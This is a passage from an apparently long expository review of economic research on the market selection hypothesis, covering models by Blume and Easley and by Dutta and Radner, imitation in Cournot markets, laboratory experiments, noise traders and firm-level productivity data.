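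This example is consistent with the first half of the hypothesis but contradicts the second. An economist who assumed equilibrium would predict steady prices, but the prices would never be steady.

The example proves that selection among maximizers need not lead to equilibrium, and it gives a condition to look for, but it doesn't show how many real markets meet that condition. The equilibrium is unstable only if people cut their relative purchases of a good by less than about a quarter when its relative price doubles. Such goods exist, but dealers would normally store bolts in the cheap year and sell them in the expensive one, which would reduce the swings. Owners with different preferences might also invest less before a bad year.

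### How efficient firms can disappear

With only two firms, the economy at least wastes no labor. It makes the wrong mixture of goods, but it could not make more bolts without making fewer nuts. Blume and Easley then added two inefficient firms. One unit of labor produces the following crates:

| | Bolts | Nuts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

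Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient because a combination of firms 1 and 2 can outproduce either of them. If firm 1 uses 89 percent of a unit of labor and firm 2 uses the rest, together they make as many bolts as firm 3 and more nuts, 0.19 crates compared with 0.15. In a competitive equilibrium, only firms 1 and 2 produce.

The economy reaches that equilibrium if r is above −1.71. Just below this value, it goes into a two-year cycle in which only the efficient firms survive. Firm 4 also survives once r falls below −1.778, and firm 2 disappears at −5.243. Below about −7.64, only the two inefficient firms are left.

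To see how this can happen, take r = −8, where firms 3 and 4 share the market in a two-year cycle. My calculation from the model's equations gives the factor by which each firm's share of funds changes in each kind of year, if firms 1 and 2 are too small to affect prices:

| | Bolts plentiful | Bolts scarce | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0.49 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Firm 2 | 1.80 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
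| Firm 3 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Firm 4 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Firm 1 does better than firm 3 when bolts are scarce and worse when they are plentiful. Its average factor is the highest of the four, but growth over the cycle depends on the product of the two factors, since a firm that doubles and then halves ends where it started. Firm 1 therefore loses more than 1 percent every two years, and firm 2 loses 44 percent. The inefficient firms make a more even mixture of the two goods, so a collapse in either price hurts them less.

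A better method may therefore fail to spread even after somebody finds it. Blume and Easley considered an economy in which only firms 3 and 4 exist and r is low enough for a four-year cycle. An entrepreneur then discovers firm 1's method, which any competitive equilibrium would use. If he starts with little capital, he loses that capital. In their simulations he loses it even when he starts with a third of the economy's capital. Yet he meets Winter's requirement that somebody try the best method and keep using it.

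The example also limits the first half of the hypothesis, because firms 3 and 4 need not be maximizers. An owner who knew both efficient methods but combined them clumsily could produce exactly what firm 3 does, and he would then outlast two firms that maximized with what they had. This does not contradict the theorem, since neither efficient firm's return is consistently higher than his.

If firms 1 and 2 merged, the theorem would apply. The merged firm could move money each year toward whichever good would be scarce, and it would drive out firms 3 and 4. While the two efficient firms remain separate, each can invest its earnings only in its own method, even in years when its owner knows the other method will pay more.

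### Selection among investors

Investors can have the same effect as a merger if they are free to put money into any firm. Blume and Easley added a market that lets them do this, along with a market for loans. If all investors foresee prices correctly, they fund only the firms with the highest return. Provided that some firm maximizes with each technology, non-maximizers never operate and the economy is in competitive equilibrium from the beginning.

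Both halves of the hypothesis are then true, but not because of selection. The bad firms never open, so competition does not have to remove them. Investors have done in advance all the calculation that Alchian and Friedman did not want to attribute to managers.

Selection matters only if investors disagree. It then acts on the investors, because a firm can keep losing money as long as its backers have money to give it. Friedman treated firms that survive on outside money as an exception. Where firms routinely raise money from investors, he would also need to show that people who back bad firms eventually run out of money.

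They may not. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, r is −3 and investors can choose among the bolt maker, the nut maker and a wasteful nut maker that gets only 80 percent as much from its labor. A stubborn investor always puts 87.5 percent of his money into bolts and 12.5 percent into the wasteful firm. A careful investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody forecast correctly. At those prices the two efficient firms would pay the same, so he does not mind how he divides his money between them.

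If the careful investor owned everything, he would put 53 percent into bolts, and his forecast would come true. When he owns slightly less, the rule Blume and Easley gave him puts too little into bolts, so bolts become scarce and the bolt maker pays its investors more. The stubborn investor has most of his money in the bolt maker. Once it pays about 7 percent more than the efficient nut maker, he earns more overall than the careful investor, despite what he wastes.

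The careful investor takes over only if he starts with more than about 99.94 percent of the wealth. Otherwise his share ends up fluctuating between roughly 38 and 71 percent. The stubborn investor keeps the rest, and the wasteful firm receives between 4 and 8 percent of all investment every year, indefinitely, so both halves of the hypothesis fail.

This result depends heavily on the careful investor's rule. His beliefs determine what he does when he owns everything, but they allow many ways of dividing his money when he does not. Blume and Easley chose a cubic formula that keeps him from taking over from some starting points, and they acknowledge that other formulas of the same kind would let him take over from any. The example therefore shows that reasonable-looking beliefs do not guarantee selection, but not that wasteful firms usually find permanent backers.

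With the preferences in these examples and equal patience, an investor who predicts returns correctly, whatever mistakes other people make, gradually takes all the wealth from anyone who backs only non-maximizing firms. But he has to know a great deal about other investors. Blume and Easley imagine one with mistaken beliefs who normally puts all his money into one sound firm but moves it to a different sound firm every thirteenth year. The perfect forecaster must move his own money in the opposite direction at exactly those times. Blume and Easley think assuming such a person exists begs the question, since somebody would have to explain how he came to know so much about everyone else.

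The investor who switches every thirteenth year also survives, because both of the firms he chooses are maximizers. Like the managers Friedman wrote about, he does the right thing for the wrong reasons, and those reasons don't prevent him from surviving in the market.

### What Friedman could answer

Friedman's best reply is that his hypothesis was about how firms behave. In the economy with only a bolt maker and a nut maker, both firms maximize profits every year, however wildly their prices move. He could say that the example confirms his hypothesis and refutes a different one, that markets settle down and use labor efficiently.

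The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful. Economists assume maximization largely to predict prices and quantities, and they usually derive those predictions by also assuming equilibrium. If the economy cycles, an economist who knows that every firm maximizes profits still needs the history of the firms' retained earnings to predict next year's price.

Friedman could also point to the words "wide range of circumstances". The cases where selection fails in the retained-earnings model require goods that people strongly prefer to use together, production that takes time, and owners who can invest only in their own firms. He would expect someone to store the cheap good, lend to the efficient entrepreneur or merge firms 1 and 2, because doing so would be profitable. I think this is probably right about many markets. But the defense is weaker than it looks because it relies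 on people who notice an opportunity and act on it, and Friedman's argument was supposed to work without them. Firms with no such people would have to rely on selection alone, which fails in these cases.

Letting firms learn does not obviously help either. Blume and Easley left learning out to study selection by itself, but they argue that their conclusions would survive it. Even if experiment and imitation had already turned every firm into a maximizer, somebody would still have to divide the capital correctly between firms 1 and 2. Learning can also go wrong when firms change the conditions they are learning about by acting on what they learn. A bolt maker who concludes from last year's high price that bolts are profitable will expand just before the price collapses.

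Finally, Friedman could say that we should judge a model of selection by its predictions, like any other model. It has more parts than the assumption of maximization, and an economist who wants to know the effect of a small tax may not need the extra parts. Koopmans could have agreed. Boland, in *Contemporary Methodology vs Popper's Philosophy of Science*, quotes Koopmans's description of economic theory as "a sequence of conceptual models", each expressing some aspect of a more complicated reality in simplified form. Maximization can be one of those models. But to specify when it works, as Friedman required, economists need the model of selection. In the example with a bolt maker and a nut maker, economists using that model would know to measure how readily consumers replace one good with the other before assuming that the market is in equilibrium.

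## Does selection favor profit maximizers or some other kind of firm?

Economists who take Koopmans's advice and model selection directly sometimes find that it favors firms that do not maximize profit. The simplest reason is that maximizing expected profit can be risky. A gamble can have a high expected profit because it occasionally pays an enormous amount, yet a firm that keeps taking it may be almost certain to go bankrupt.

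### Staking everything

Suppose a firm can make an even-money bet once a year, with a 60 percent chance of winning. If it stakes 10, it ends up with either 20 or nothing, which is 12 on average. To maximize its expected wealth, it should therefore stake everything it has every year. After 20 years its expected wealth is 38 times what it started with, but it has money left only if it has won all 20 bets. The chance of that is 0.6 to the 20th power, or about 1 in 27,000. The average is high only because the rare winner has more than a million times its starting wealth.

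If a firm stakes a fraction f of its wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run it wins about 60 percent of its bets, so the logarithm of its wealth grows each year by an average of

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.2. A firm that stakes 20 percent and wins 12 bets out of 20 ends up with 1.5 times its starting wealth. If it had staked 50 percent each time, the same results would have left it with about half its starting wealth, even though its expected wealth would have grown by 10 percent a year.

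Which firms do better also depends on whether we count firms or money. Suppose a million firms stake everything, another million stake 20 percent, and all their bets are independent. After 20 years, only about 37 of the first million are left, but they own about 95 percent of all the money. After 40 years, almost certainly none of them are left. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, describe an earlier model by Dutta and Sundaram in which cautious firms similarly come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

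An owner with shares in all the firms that stake everything could pool their money each year and earn almost exactly 20 percent, so staking everything would be the right policy for him. Pooling doesn't help if every firm bets on the same event, such as the price of oil, because the first loss ruins them all.

Blume and Easley studied this kind of shared risk in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), ten years before their model of firms. As Dutta and Radner summarize it, investors' wealth rises and falls but nobody goes bankrupt, and the decision rule most likely to succeed need not be the one that maximizes an investor's utility. To see why, suppose a market sells one ticket that pays if the summer is dry, which has a 60 percent chance, and another that pays if it is wet. Investors all spend the same fraction of their wealth on tickets, and the holders of the winning ticket share all the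 money.

Suppose one investor bets a fraction a of his money on a dry summer and the rest on a wet one, while another bets b and 1 − b. A dry summer multiplies the first investor's wealth relative to the second's by a/b, and a wet summer multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Ticket prices cancel out because both investors pay the same ones. In the long run, nobody can beat an investor who matches the true chances by putting 60 percent on dry and 40 percent on wet.

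A bold investor who knows the true chances but always puts 90 percent of his money on dry can lose out to an ignorant one who thinks the chances are equal and splits his money evenly. A dry summer multiplies the ratio of the bold investor's wealth to the other's by 1.8, but a wet one cuts it to a fifth. Over many years the ratio shrinks by an average of about 25 percent a year, so the investor with the wrong belief ends up with nearly all the wealth in the market.

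### Why a firm that maximizes dividends eventually fails

Few firms stake everything on one event, but Dutta and Radner showed that a profit maximizer may be certain to fail even if it takes sensible precautions. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around a positive average. The firm adds them to its cash, from which the owner withdraws money for himself and his investors. The firm fails when its cash reaches zero.

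Dutta and Radner defined profit as the expected total of all withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the market rate of interest. They did not use earnings, because an owner maximizing expected earnings would never withdraw anything, so his investors would never see a return.

Cash protects the firm against a run of losses, but each additional unit adds less protection. At some level, another unit is worth no more inside the firm than in the investors' hands. The profit-maximizing owner pays out everything above this level and nothing below it. Because cash never rises above this level, there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it all up, and given enough time this is certain to happen.

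Suppose a firm earns an average of 10 a year with a standard deviation of 20, and the interest rate is 5 percent. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, the barrier is about 84. A firm that starts with this much cash is worth 200 to its owner and investors, and it lasts an average of 121 years. If it pays out 8 a year instead, its cash tends to grow and it has a 57 percent chance of never failing, but its payments are worth only 134.

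When the maximizer can choose among projects, its attitude to risk depends on how much cash it has. Close to bankruptcy, it picks the project with the highest average earnings relative to variance, as a firm that cared only about survival would. At the barrier, it picks the project with the highest average earnings, however risky. So an outsider who studied the firm only when it was close to bankruptcy could easily conclude that its goal was survival.

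Dutta and Radner argued that a firm only has to match the return available elsewhere in the market to attract investors. Suppose the firm in the example also needs 20 to set up, so that investors put in 104. They will accept payments worth 134, even though the firm could be worth 200, if their money would earn no more elsewhere. Where firms differ enough in productivity, the more productive ones can match the market return without maximizing profit. If new maximizers and new cautious firms keep arriving, the cautious ones that never fail accumulate, and maximizers eventually make up a negligible share of the survivors.

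This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Every available action carries some risk, so no firm can make itself completely safe.
- As a firm grows, additional capital eventually earns less than the rate of interest. Otherwise the owner might do better to keep all the money in the firm.
- Investors do not rescue a firm that has run out of cash. Dutta and Radner argued that their result would survive if rescues were possible but became more expensive each time, because the owner would eventually give up.
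- Competitors cannot copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If they could, investors would fund only maximizers.

Takeovers could also undo the result. A cautious firm that survives accumulates cash, and a buyer could profit by taking over the firm and paying out the cash. Dutta and Radner thought that the cost of a takeover would limit this but might not prevent it. The firms in their model do not compete for customers. Their preliminary work on firms that do compete suggested that competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of maximizers.

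"Eventually" may also mean a very long time. If ten maximizers and one cautious firm of the kind in the example start every year, it will take more than 2,000 years for the cautious firms to outnumber the maximizers. By then, changes in the technology, the customers and the interest rate will have changed the calculation.

The failure of a maximizing firm is not necessarily a failure for its owner either. He has taken out all the money he thought would be worth more elsewhere, and if he uses it to start other firms, it remains invested after the first firm closes. Counting firms is a fair test of Friedman's claim, because he wrote about which businesses prosper. But an economist who wants to know how most capital behaves should track capital rather than firms, and the answer may be more favorable to maximization.

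### Beating a rival at your own expense

Alchian remarked that a firm needs only to do better than its actual rivals. In a market with few firms, it can do this by hurting them. Suppose two firms sell the same good, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both produce 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. Neither can earn more by changing its output while the other's stays the same. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analyzed such markets in 1838.

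If one firm raises its output to 45, the price falls to 25. That firm now earns 675, which is 225 less than before, and its rival earns 450, which is 450 less. A firm that produces 45 can never earn less than its rival. If the rival produces q, both firms earn 45 − q per unit, so the first firm's total profit minus the rival's is (45 − q)², which is never negative. If both firms produce 45, they sell at cost and earn nothing, as under perfect competition.

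In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), Schaffer used this kind of "spiteful" behavior to show that Friedman's claim is not generally true. A spiteful firm lowers its own chance of survival by not maximizing profit, but it is still more likely to survive than the maximizers it competes with. Spite has this effect only when a firm has market power, meaning that it can move the price by itself. In the example, the equilibrium price falls from 40 with two firms to 20 with eight, and to below 11, just above cost, with 90. With that many firms, a firm gains almost nothing from spite, because ordinary profit maximization leads to nearly the same output.

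Spite also helps a firm survive only if selection depends on its profit relative to that of the rivals it has hurt. This might happen if the market had room for only one of them, or if shareholders dismissed managers whose firms earned less than a local rival. But suppose there are a hundred such markets, and firms expand by using their profits to open branches in the others. A spiteful firm earning 675 then grows more slowly than the firms earning 900 in markets without spite.

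Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, starts from this wider comparison. His model economy has many markets with two firms each, and a firm must earn at least the economy's average profit to survive in the long run. Here selection leads to collusion. In the example, two colluding firms each produce 22.5 units and earn 1,012.50. As more pairs collude, average profit rises above 900, and firms that earn only 900 have to look for something better. A colluding pair never has to, because no pair can earn a higher joint profit. So the same demand and costs can lead to competition or collusion, depending on whose profits a firm has to match.

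### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can reach the spiteful output without wanting to hurt anybody. In a working paper published the next year as *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1996) studied firms that tend to copy whatever output has been most successful and occasionally try something else. He proved that in the long run they all produce the competitive output, which economists also call "Walrasian" after Léon Walras.

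Suppose both firms in the example are producing 30 and one tries 35. The price falls to 35, so it earns 875 and its rival 750. This is less than the 900 it earned before, but a rival that compares only this year's profits sees that 35 did better than 30 and copies it. Both then earn 700. Further experiments push output up in the same way until it reaches 45. Any firm that experiments alone from there does worse than its rival and goes back, so the firms can leave 45 only if both experiment at once, which almost never happens if experiments are rare. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) extended the result to a wider class of situations, including the use of a shared resource such as a fishery.

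In the economy with bolts and nuts, the market might never reach competitive equilibrium even though every firm maximized its profit. Here neither firm maximizes its profit, yet the market reaches the competitive price. An economist who assumed that these firms took the price as given and maximized profit would predict their output correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

The result depends on what firms remember. If the rival in the example remembers earning 900 when it produced 30, it will see that this beats 875 and go back to 30. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, showed that when firms remember at least one earlier period, they can settle at any output between the Cournot and the competitive level.

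Vega-Redondo's theorem also depends on the firms having the same costs. Suppose both produce 45, but one has a unit cost of 9 instead of 10. If it cuts its output to 40, the price rises to 15, and it earns 240 while its rival earns 225. The rival then copies the lower output, although the other firm earned more because of its lower cost. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that even the slightest difference in costs undermines the theorem. In the long run, firms spend some of their time at every output they could have in common. In the paper's experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behavior well.

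### Imitation in the laboratory

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997), an early version of a study published in 1999, reports an experiment on whether information about rivals makes people compete harder. In groups of four, 120 people, many of them students, played owners of competing firms for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In each round after the first, each player had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change output. Players earned real money in proportion to their profits, plus a fixed amount each round.

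With these numbers, four colluding firms would produce 49.5 units in total, firms in a Cournot equilibrium 79.2, and competitive firms 99. There were five versions of the game, with six groups in each:

| What players knew about the market | What they learned about rivals | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Combined output only | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
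| A few general facts | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 93.6 |

The first two versions give the cleanest test, since they differ only in what players learned about each rival. This information raised average output by 9 units. At these outputs the price would be 17.40 without the information and 8.40 with it, so the profit on each unit would fall by more than half. Across all versions, players earned about 25 marks each, compared with about 43 if they had played the Cournot equilibrium throughout.

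The other versions are harder to interpret. Players who knew nothing about the market or their rivals produced nearly as much as imitation theory predicts, although they could not see anyone to imitate. Those who saw their rivals' results but knew nothing about the market lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspected that some had not understood the situation. The researchers also excluded one group from the third version because one player kept choosing the maximum output, or close to it, while two others produced nothing.

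Pure imitators were also a minority. Of the 24 players who had full information, 16 moved significantly toward the output that would have earned them the most, and only six moved significantly toward the output of the most profitable rival. The experiment tests imitation, not selection, because no player could go out of business. But it suggests that a few imitators can make a market noticeably more competitive even when most players are trying to maximize profit.

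Firms that learn only from their own results may instead move toward collusion. Huck and colleagues simulated four firms that each repeated a change in output if profit had risen and reversed it if profit had fallen. The firms settled at a total output of about 57, not far from the fully collusive level. If they all happen to cut output together, they all earn more, so they all cut it again. The clerk in the earlier example found the best price with much the same rule because he had no rivals.

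Forty rounds may also be too few. Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and colleagues shortened each round to four seconds so that people could play 1,200 of them. In the first 50 rounds the players competed hard, as they had in earlier studies, which took this for the long-run result. But after about 100 rounds their output began to fall. Pairs of firms eventually came close to full collusion, and markets with three firms often produced well below the Cournot output.

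Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the long experiment and again found that pairs learned to collude. But none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the Cournot level. Imitation may therefore explain lasting competition better in markets with four firms than in markets with two. A real firm that sets its output once a year would need more than a thousand years to gain as much experience as these players.

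### Can traders with wrong beliefs survive?

A firm may also outlast a better-informed rival because it is wrong about the world. Economists have mostly studied this with traders in financial markets. The traditional view is that traders with mistaken beliefs lose money to those with accurate ones until the mistaken traders no longer affect the market. Blume and Easley describe this as an old Chicago School argument that people often wrongly attribute to Friedman, and they credit Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner with working out what it implies for asset prices.

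J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues challenged this view in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). They considered traders who underestimate risk and are too small a group to affect prices. These traders take more risk than traders who have the same preferences but judge risk accurately, so they earn more on average. De Long and colleagues found that the traders who underestimate risk could come to own most of the wealth.

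A mistaken belief can help a trader grow richer. Suppose two traders can bet at even odds every round, and the true chance of winning is 60 percent. Both are cautious enough that doubling their spending would cut the value they place on an extra dollar to a quarter. One knows the true chance and stakes 10 percent of his savings. The other thinks it is 70 percent and stakes 21 percent. His optimism offsets his caution, bringing his stake close to the 20 percent that makes wealth grow fastest. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, after 500 rounds the optimist typically has about twelve times as much as the accurate trader.

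But if they choose how much to save, they will save different fractions of their wealth. Suppose both give the next round's satisfaction 98 percent of the weight they give this round's. The accurate trader then spends 1.5 percent of his wealth each round. The optimist spends 3.1 percent because he expects his bets to make him rich. The extra spending costs him more than his better stake earns, and after 500 rounds he typically has about 1/280 as much as the accurate trader.

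The overconfident traders in De Long and colleagues' model could win even though they spent more, so saving does not explain everything. The model also took prices as given. In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni let traders' demands determine prices and assumed complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on any possible event that pays only if the event happens. He found that among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs drive out those whose beliefs stay wrong. Blume and Easley reached a similar conclusion in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), and showed that it can fail when markets are incomplete.

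The proof resembles the one for firms that fund themselves from retained earnings. In a complete market, each trader buys claims on an event until the value he places on one more unit of consumption in that event, weighted by his patience and the probability he assigns to the event, equals the claim's price. All traders face the same price, so if one trader keeps assigning a lower probability than another to what actually happens, his consumption shrinks toward zero, as it did for the owner whose firm's discounted return kept falling behind.

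A trader's caution or boldness does not affect this comparison, because he offsets it by how much he saves. The bold investor who knew the chances of a dry summer could lose in the 1992 model because saving did not respond there, but he need not lose here. Patience still matters, and it can outweigh a mistaken belief. On average, the optimist gives what actually happens about 2.2 percent less probability per round than the accurate trader does. But if the optimist values the next round at 98 percent of the current one, and the accurate trader values it at only 95 percent, the optimist survives and the accurate trader does not.

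Norman considers these two papers a foundation for the market selection hypothesis. He shows that in one special case traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory. These dynamics work like the equation for the growth of chains of shops, except that here a trader's accuracy replaces a chain's growth factor.

But the foundation supports a narrower claim than Friedman's. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey models in which every trader maximizes expected utility under beliefs that may be wrong. Such models can show which maximizers outlast others, but not whether maximizers outlast people who act from habit. The theorem also assumes that traders will do almost anything to avoid having nothing to spend, which excludes a firm that risks everything to maximize its expected wealth.

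When markets are incomplete, a mistake that makes someone save more can keep him in business. Suppose two farmers cannot buy insurance, and one wrongly believes a disastrous harvest is likely. He sets aside more grain every year than his better-informed neighbor, and may end up owning the neighbor's land. Many firms likewise cannot insure against most of what might ruin them. The accurate-beliefs theorem is therefore a weaker guide to firms than to traders in a well-developed financial market.

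In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross and colleagues modeled traders who consume only at the end, so none can fall behind by spending too much earlier. If all the traders are cautious enough, a moderately optimistic trader can drive out one with accurate beliefs even though markets are complete, much as in the example with equal saving.

They also found that irrational traders can affect prices after their share of wealth has become negligible. One reason may be that a trader who has bet heavily on an unlikely event will matter if it happens, and the price of a claim on that event reflects this beforehand. So even where selection removes traders with wrong beliefs, an economist cannot leave them out when predicting prices.

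## What do data on real firms show?

Models can show only which kinds of firm selection might favor. To find out what happens in actual markets, economists now use records of sales, costs and employment for millions of firms. They ask whether inefficient firms disappear, whether efficient ones grow, and whether the survivors do what a profit maximizer would do. The answers can differ, because inefficient firms may close in a market where efficient ones grow little.

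### Do inefficient firms disappear?

Economists usually judge a firm's efficiency by its productivity, the output it gets from its inputs. Output per worker is the simplest measure, but a firm can raise it just by buying more machines. Total factor productivity allows for this by dividing output by a combination of all the inputs:

A = Y ÷ (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and M is materials. Each exponent is often set to that input's share of total cost. Suppose labor makes up 30 percent of cost, and one factory has twice as many workers as a second but the same capital and materials, and produces 30 percent more. The first factory's output per worker is 35 percent lower, but its total factor productivity is about 6 percent higher, because doubling the labor raises the combined input by only 23 percent.

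Syverson surveyed measurements of productivity in *What Determines Productivity?* (2010). Within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. The ratio is about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above this average. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above five in China and India.

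Despite these gaps, there is evidence of selection. Syverson reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. A plant's productivity relative to other plants also changes over time. About 60 to 80 percent of its lead or lag carries over from one year to the next, and at that rate only 8 to 33 percent would remain after five years. Many of the least productive plants today will therefore have closed or improved in a few years, but others will have taken their place.

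The gaps did not narrow in later American data either. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) found that the spread of total factor productivity within manufacturing industries was flat or rising from the early 1990s to 2010. A plant one standard deviation above its industry's average was about 1.5 times as productive as the average.

Some of the measured spread in productivity must be error. Surveys often take the value of a firm's machines from its accounts, and that value may have little to do with what the machines can produce. If the data include only the number of workers, a factory whose workers are more skilled will look more efficient than it is. Syverson accepts that productivity is partly "a measure of our ignorance", because it is the part of output that the measured inputs don't explain. But he notes that studies that measured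 it in several ways usually reached similar results. Other economists have suggested that worsening survey errors caused the recent rise in the spread. Decker and colleagues reply that the spread in revenue per worker also rose in administrative records.

Large productivity gaps can also persist where selection works as it should. Syverson explains this with a model in which each firm has its own productivity and must pay a fixed cost to operate. Firms below a certain productivity make losses and close, while the rest stay open. In the example of towns with one shop each, where demand is 100 minus the price and the rent is 300, a shop can survive with any unit cost up to about 65. Leaving the rent aside, a shop with a unit cost of 34 is then 1.9 times as productive as the least efficient survivor. It doesn't take over the other town because customers there won't travel. If new competitors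 reduced demand to 90 minus the price, the limit would fall to about 55, but shops with many different costs could still survive. Foster, Grim and colleagues mention other explanations, such as the cost of adjusting a firm's size.

Every shop in this example may be charging the most profitable price for its own costs. A gap in productivity is therefore poor evidence against Friedman's claim that firms make the best of whatever opportunities they have. It is better evidence against the idea that competition soon brings every firm up to the best known method. An inefficient owner may still be maximizing his profit, unless he could cheaply copy the efficient owner's method and has not done so.

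### Does selection reward efficiency or profit?

Most surveys record a plant's revenue rather than the number of units it made, so economists have often used revenue to measure output. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. One makes 110 loads and sells them for 90 each, and the other makes 100 loads and sells them for 105 each. The first plant is 10 percent more efficient, but its revenue is 9,900 against 10,500, so it appears about 6 percent less productive.

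Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. They found that producers with higher physical productivity, measured in units, tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Efficient producers have lower costs and pass some of the saving on to customers. A producer with strong demand can charge more without being more efficient.

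Efficiency and strong demand both help a plant survive, but efficiency lowers its price while strong demand raises it. Earlier studies combined the two in a single measure based on revenue, and therefore underestimated the effect of each. The older results still have value, since Decker and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.75 between revenue productivity and physical productivity. The gaps between firms also remain when productivity is measured physically. Syverson points out that physical productivity varies even more than revenue productivity, because efficient firms charge lower prices and revenue measures therefore miss part of their advantage.

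Selection therefore acts on profit, as Alchian said, and efficiency is only one source of profit. A shop with a unit cost of 60 in a town where demand is 120 minus the price can earn 900 before rent, and so can a shop with a unit cost of 40 in a town where demand is 100 minus the price. If both pay the same rent, they are equally likely to survive, although the first shop's unit cost is 50% higher. Their survival would not show that both owners are good at keeping costs down.

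Confusing price with efficiency distorts the measured productivity of new firms most. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2005), an earlier version of the study, showed that young producers charge less than established ones. Measures based on revenue therefore understate how efficient new firms are and how much they add to an industry's productivity when they replace older firms. This result is encouraging for defenders of the selection argument.

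In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) found that higher relative productivity improved the chance of survival among newly founded American firms, but relative profitability had no significant effect. Together, the two explained only a modest part of the variation in exit. This result is less encouraging for the as-if argument than the study of quantities and prices, but the two studies need not conflict. A new firm may lose money for years while its backers wait for it to grow, so its current profit is a poor predictor of its prospects. Friedman's exception, the firm that survives on outside money, may therefore be common among firms at the age when they are most likely to fail.

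### Do efficient firms grow?

Selection can also work by moving business from worse firms to better ones, even if none of them closes. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, looked for this in 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They divided the change in each industry's productivity into an effect of improvement within firms and an effect of movement between them:

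change = sum of (average share × change in productivity) + sum of (change in share × average productivity)

A firm's share is its share of the industry's workers, and the averages cover two consecutive years. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, which produce 100 and 200 units per worker. The weaker firm improves to 120, and its share of the workers falls from 50 to 40 percent. The industry's productivity rises from 150 to 168. Improvement accounts for 9 of the 18 units (the weaker firm's average share of 0.45 times its gain of 20), and the movement of workers accounts for the other 9.

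In the actual data, the movement of workers between firms mattered far less. It accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9 percent in the United States and 6 percent in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1 percent, because workers moved slightly toward less productive firms. Almost all the remaining growth came from firms that became more productive. In Alchian's terms, growth came mostly from adaptation rather than adoption, at least among firms that stayed in the data. Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish a closure from a missing record, so their calculation leaves out selection through exit.

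Employment is also an imperfect measure of success, because a firm that becomes more efficient may need fewer workers. Dosi and colleagues therefore tested how well productivity predicted sales growth. They concluded that selection is weak, because in the median industry productivity explained 19 percent of the variation in sales growth in France, 18 percent in Germany, 15 percent in the United States and 14 percent in Britain.

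A low percentage does not prove this by itself. In the earlier example, firms would grow by 5 or 3 percent in an average year, depending on which rule they followed, and luck would move growth up or down by 20 points. Even if half the firms followed each rule, the difference between the rules would explain only a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in a year's growth. Yet in a large industry the better rule would eventually take over.

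The more damaging result is that nearly all of productivity's power to explain sales growth came from changes in productivity rather than its level. A 10 percent rise in a firm's productivity went with about 2 points of extra sales growth in the same year. But a firm that stayed 10 percent more productive than its rivals from one year to the next grew hardly any faster than they did. In selection models, a more productive firm keeps gaining on its rivals for as long as it stays more productive, whereas these firms largely stopped gaining once their productivity stopped rising.

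Dosi and colleagues suggest that they may have defined industries too broadly. Fiat, Audi and Ferrari all make cars but hardly compete for the same buyers, so comparing their productivity cannot show which will grow. Within one part of the market, a firm that improves may still take customers from its closest rivals. This is plausible, and economists could test it with data on separate products. Selection also appeared stronger among smaller firms. In firms with fewer than 250 employees, movement of workers contributed a larger share of productivity growth than among bigger firms. This was true in 18 of 20 comparable industries in Britain and 10 of 11 in the United States, but in only about half of those in France and Germany.

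Another explanation is that successful owners do not want to expand. An earlier study of Italian and French firms, *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), found that efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but that neither efficiency nor profit had much connection with growth. Most of the expansion that Friedman expected of efficient firms was therefore missing in these data.

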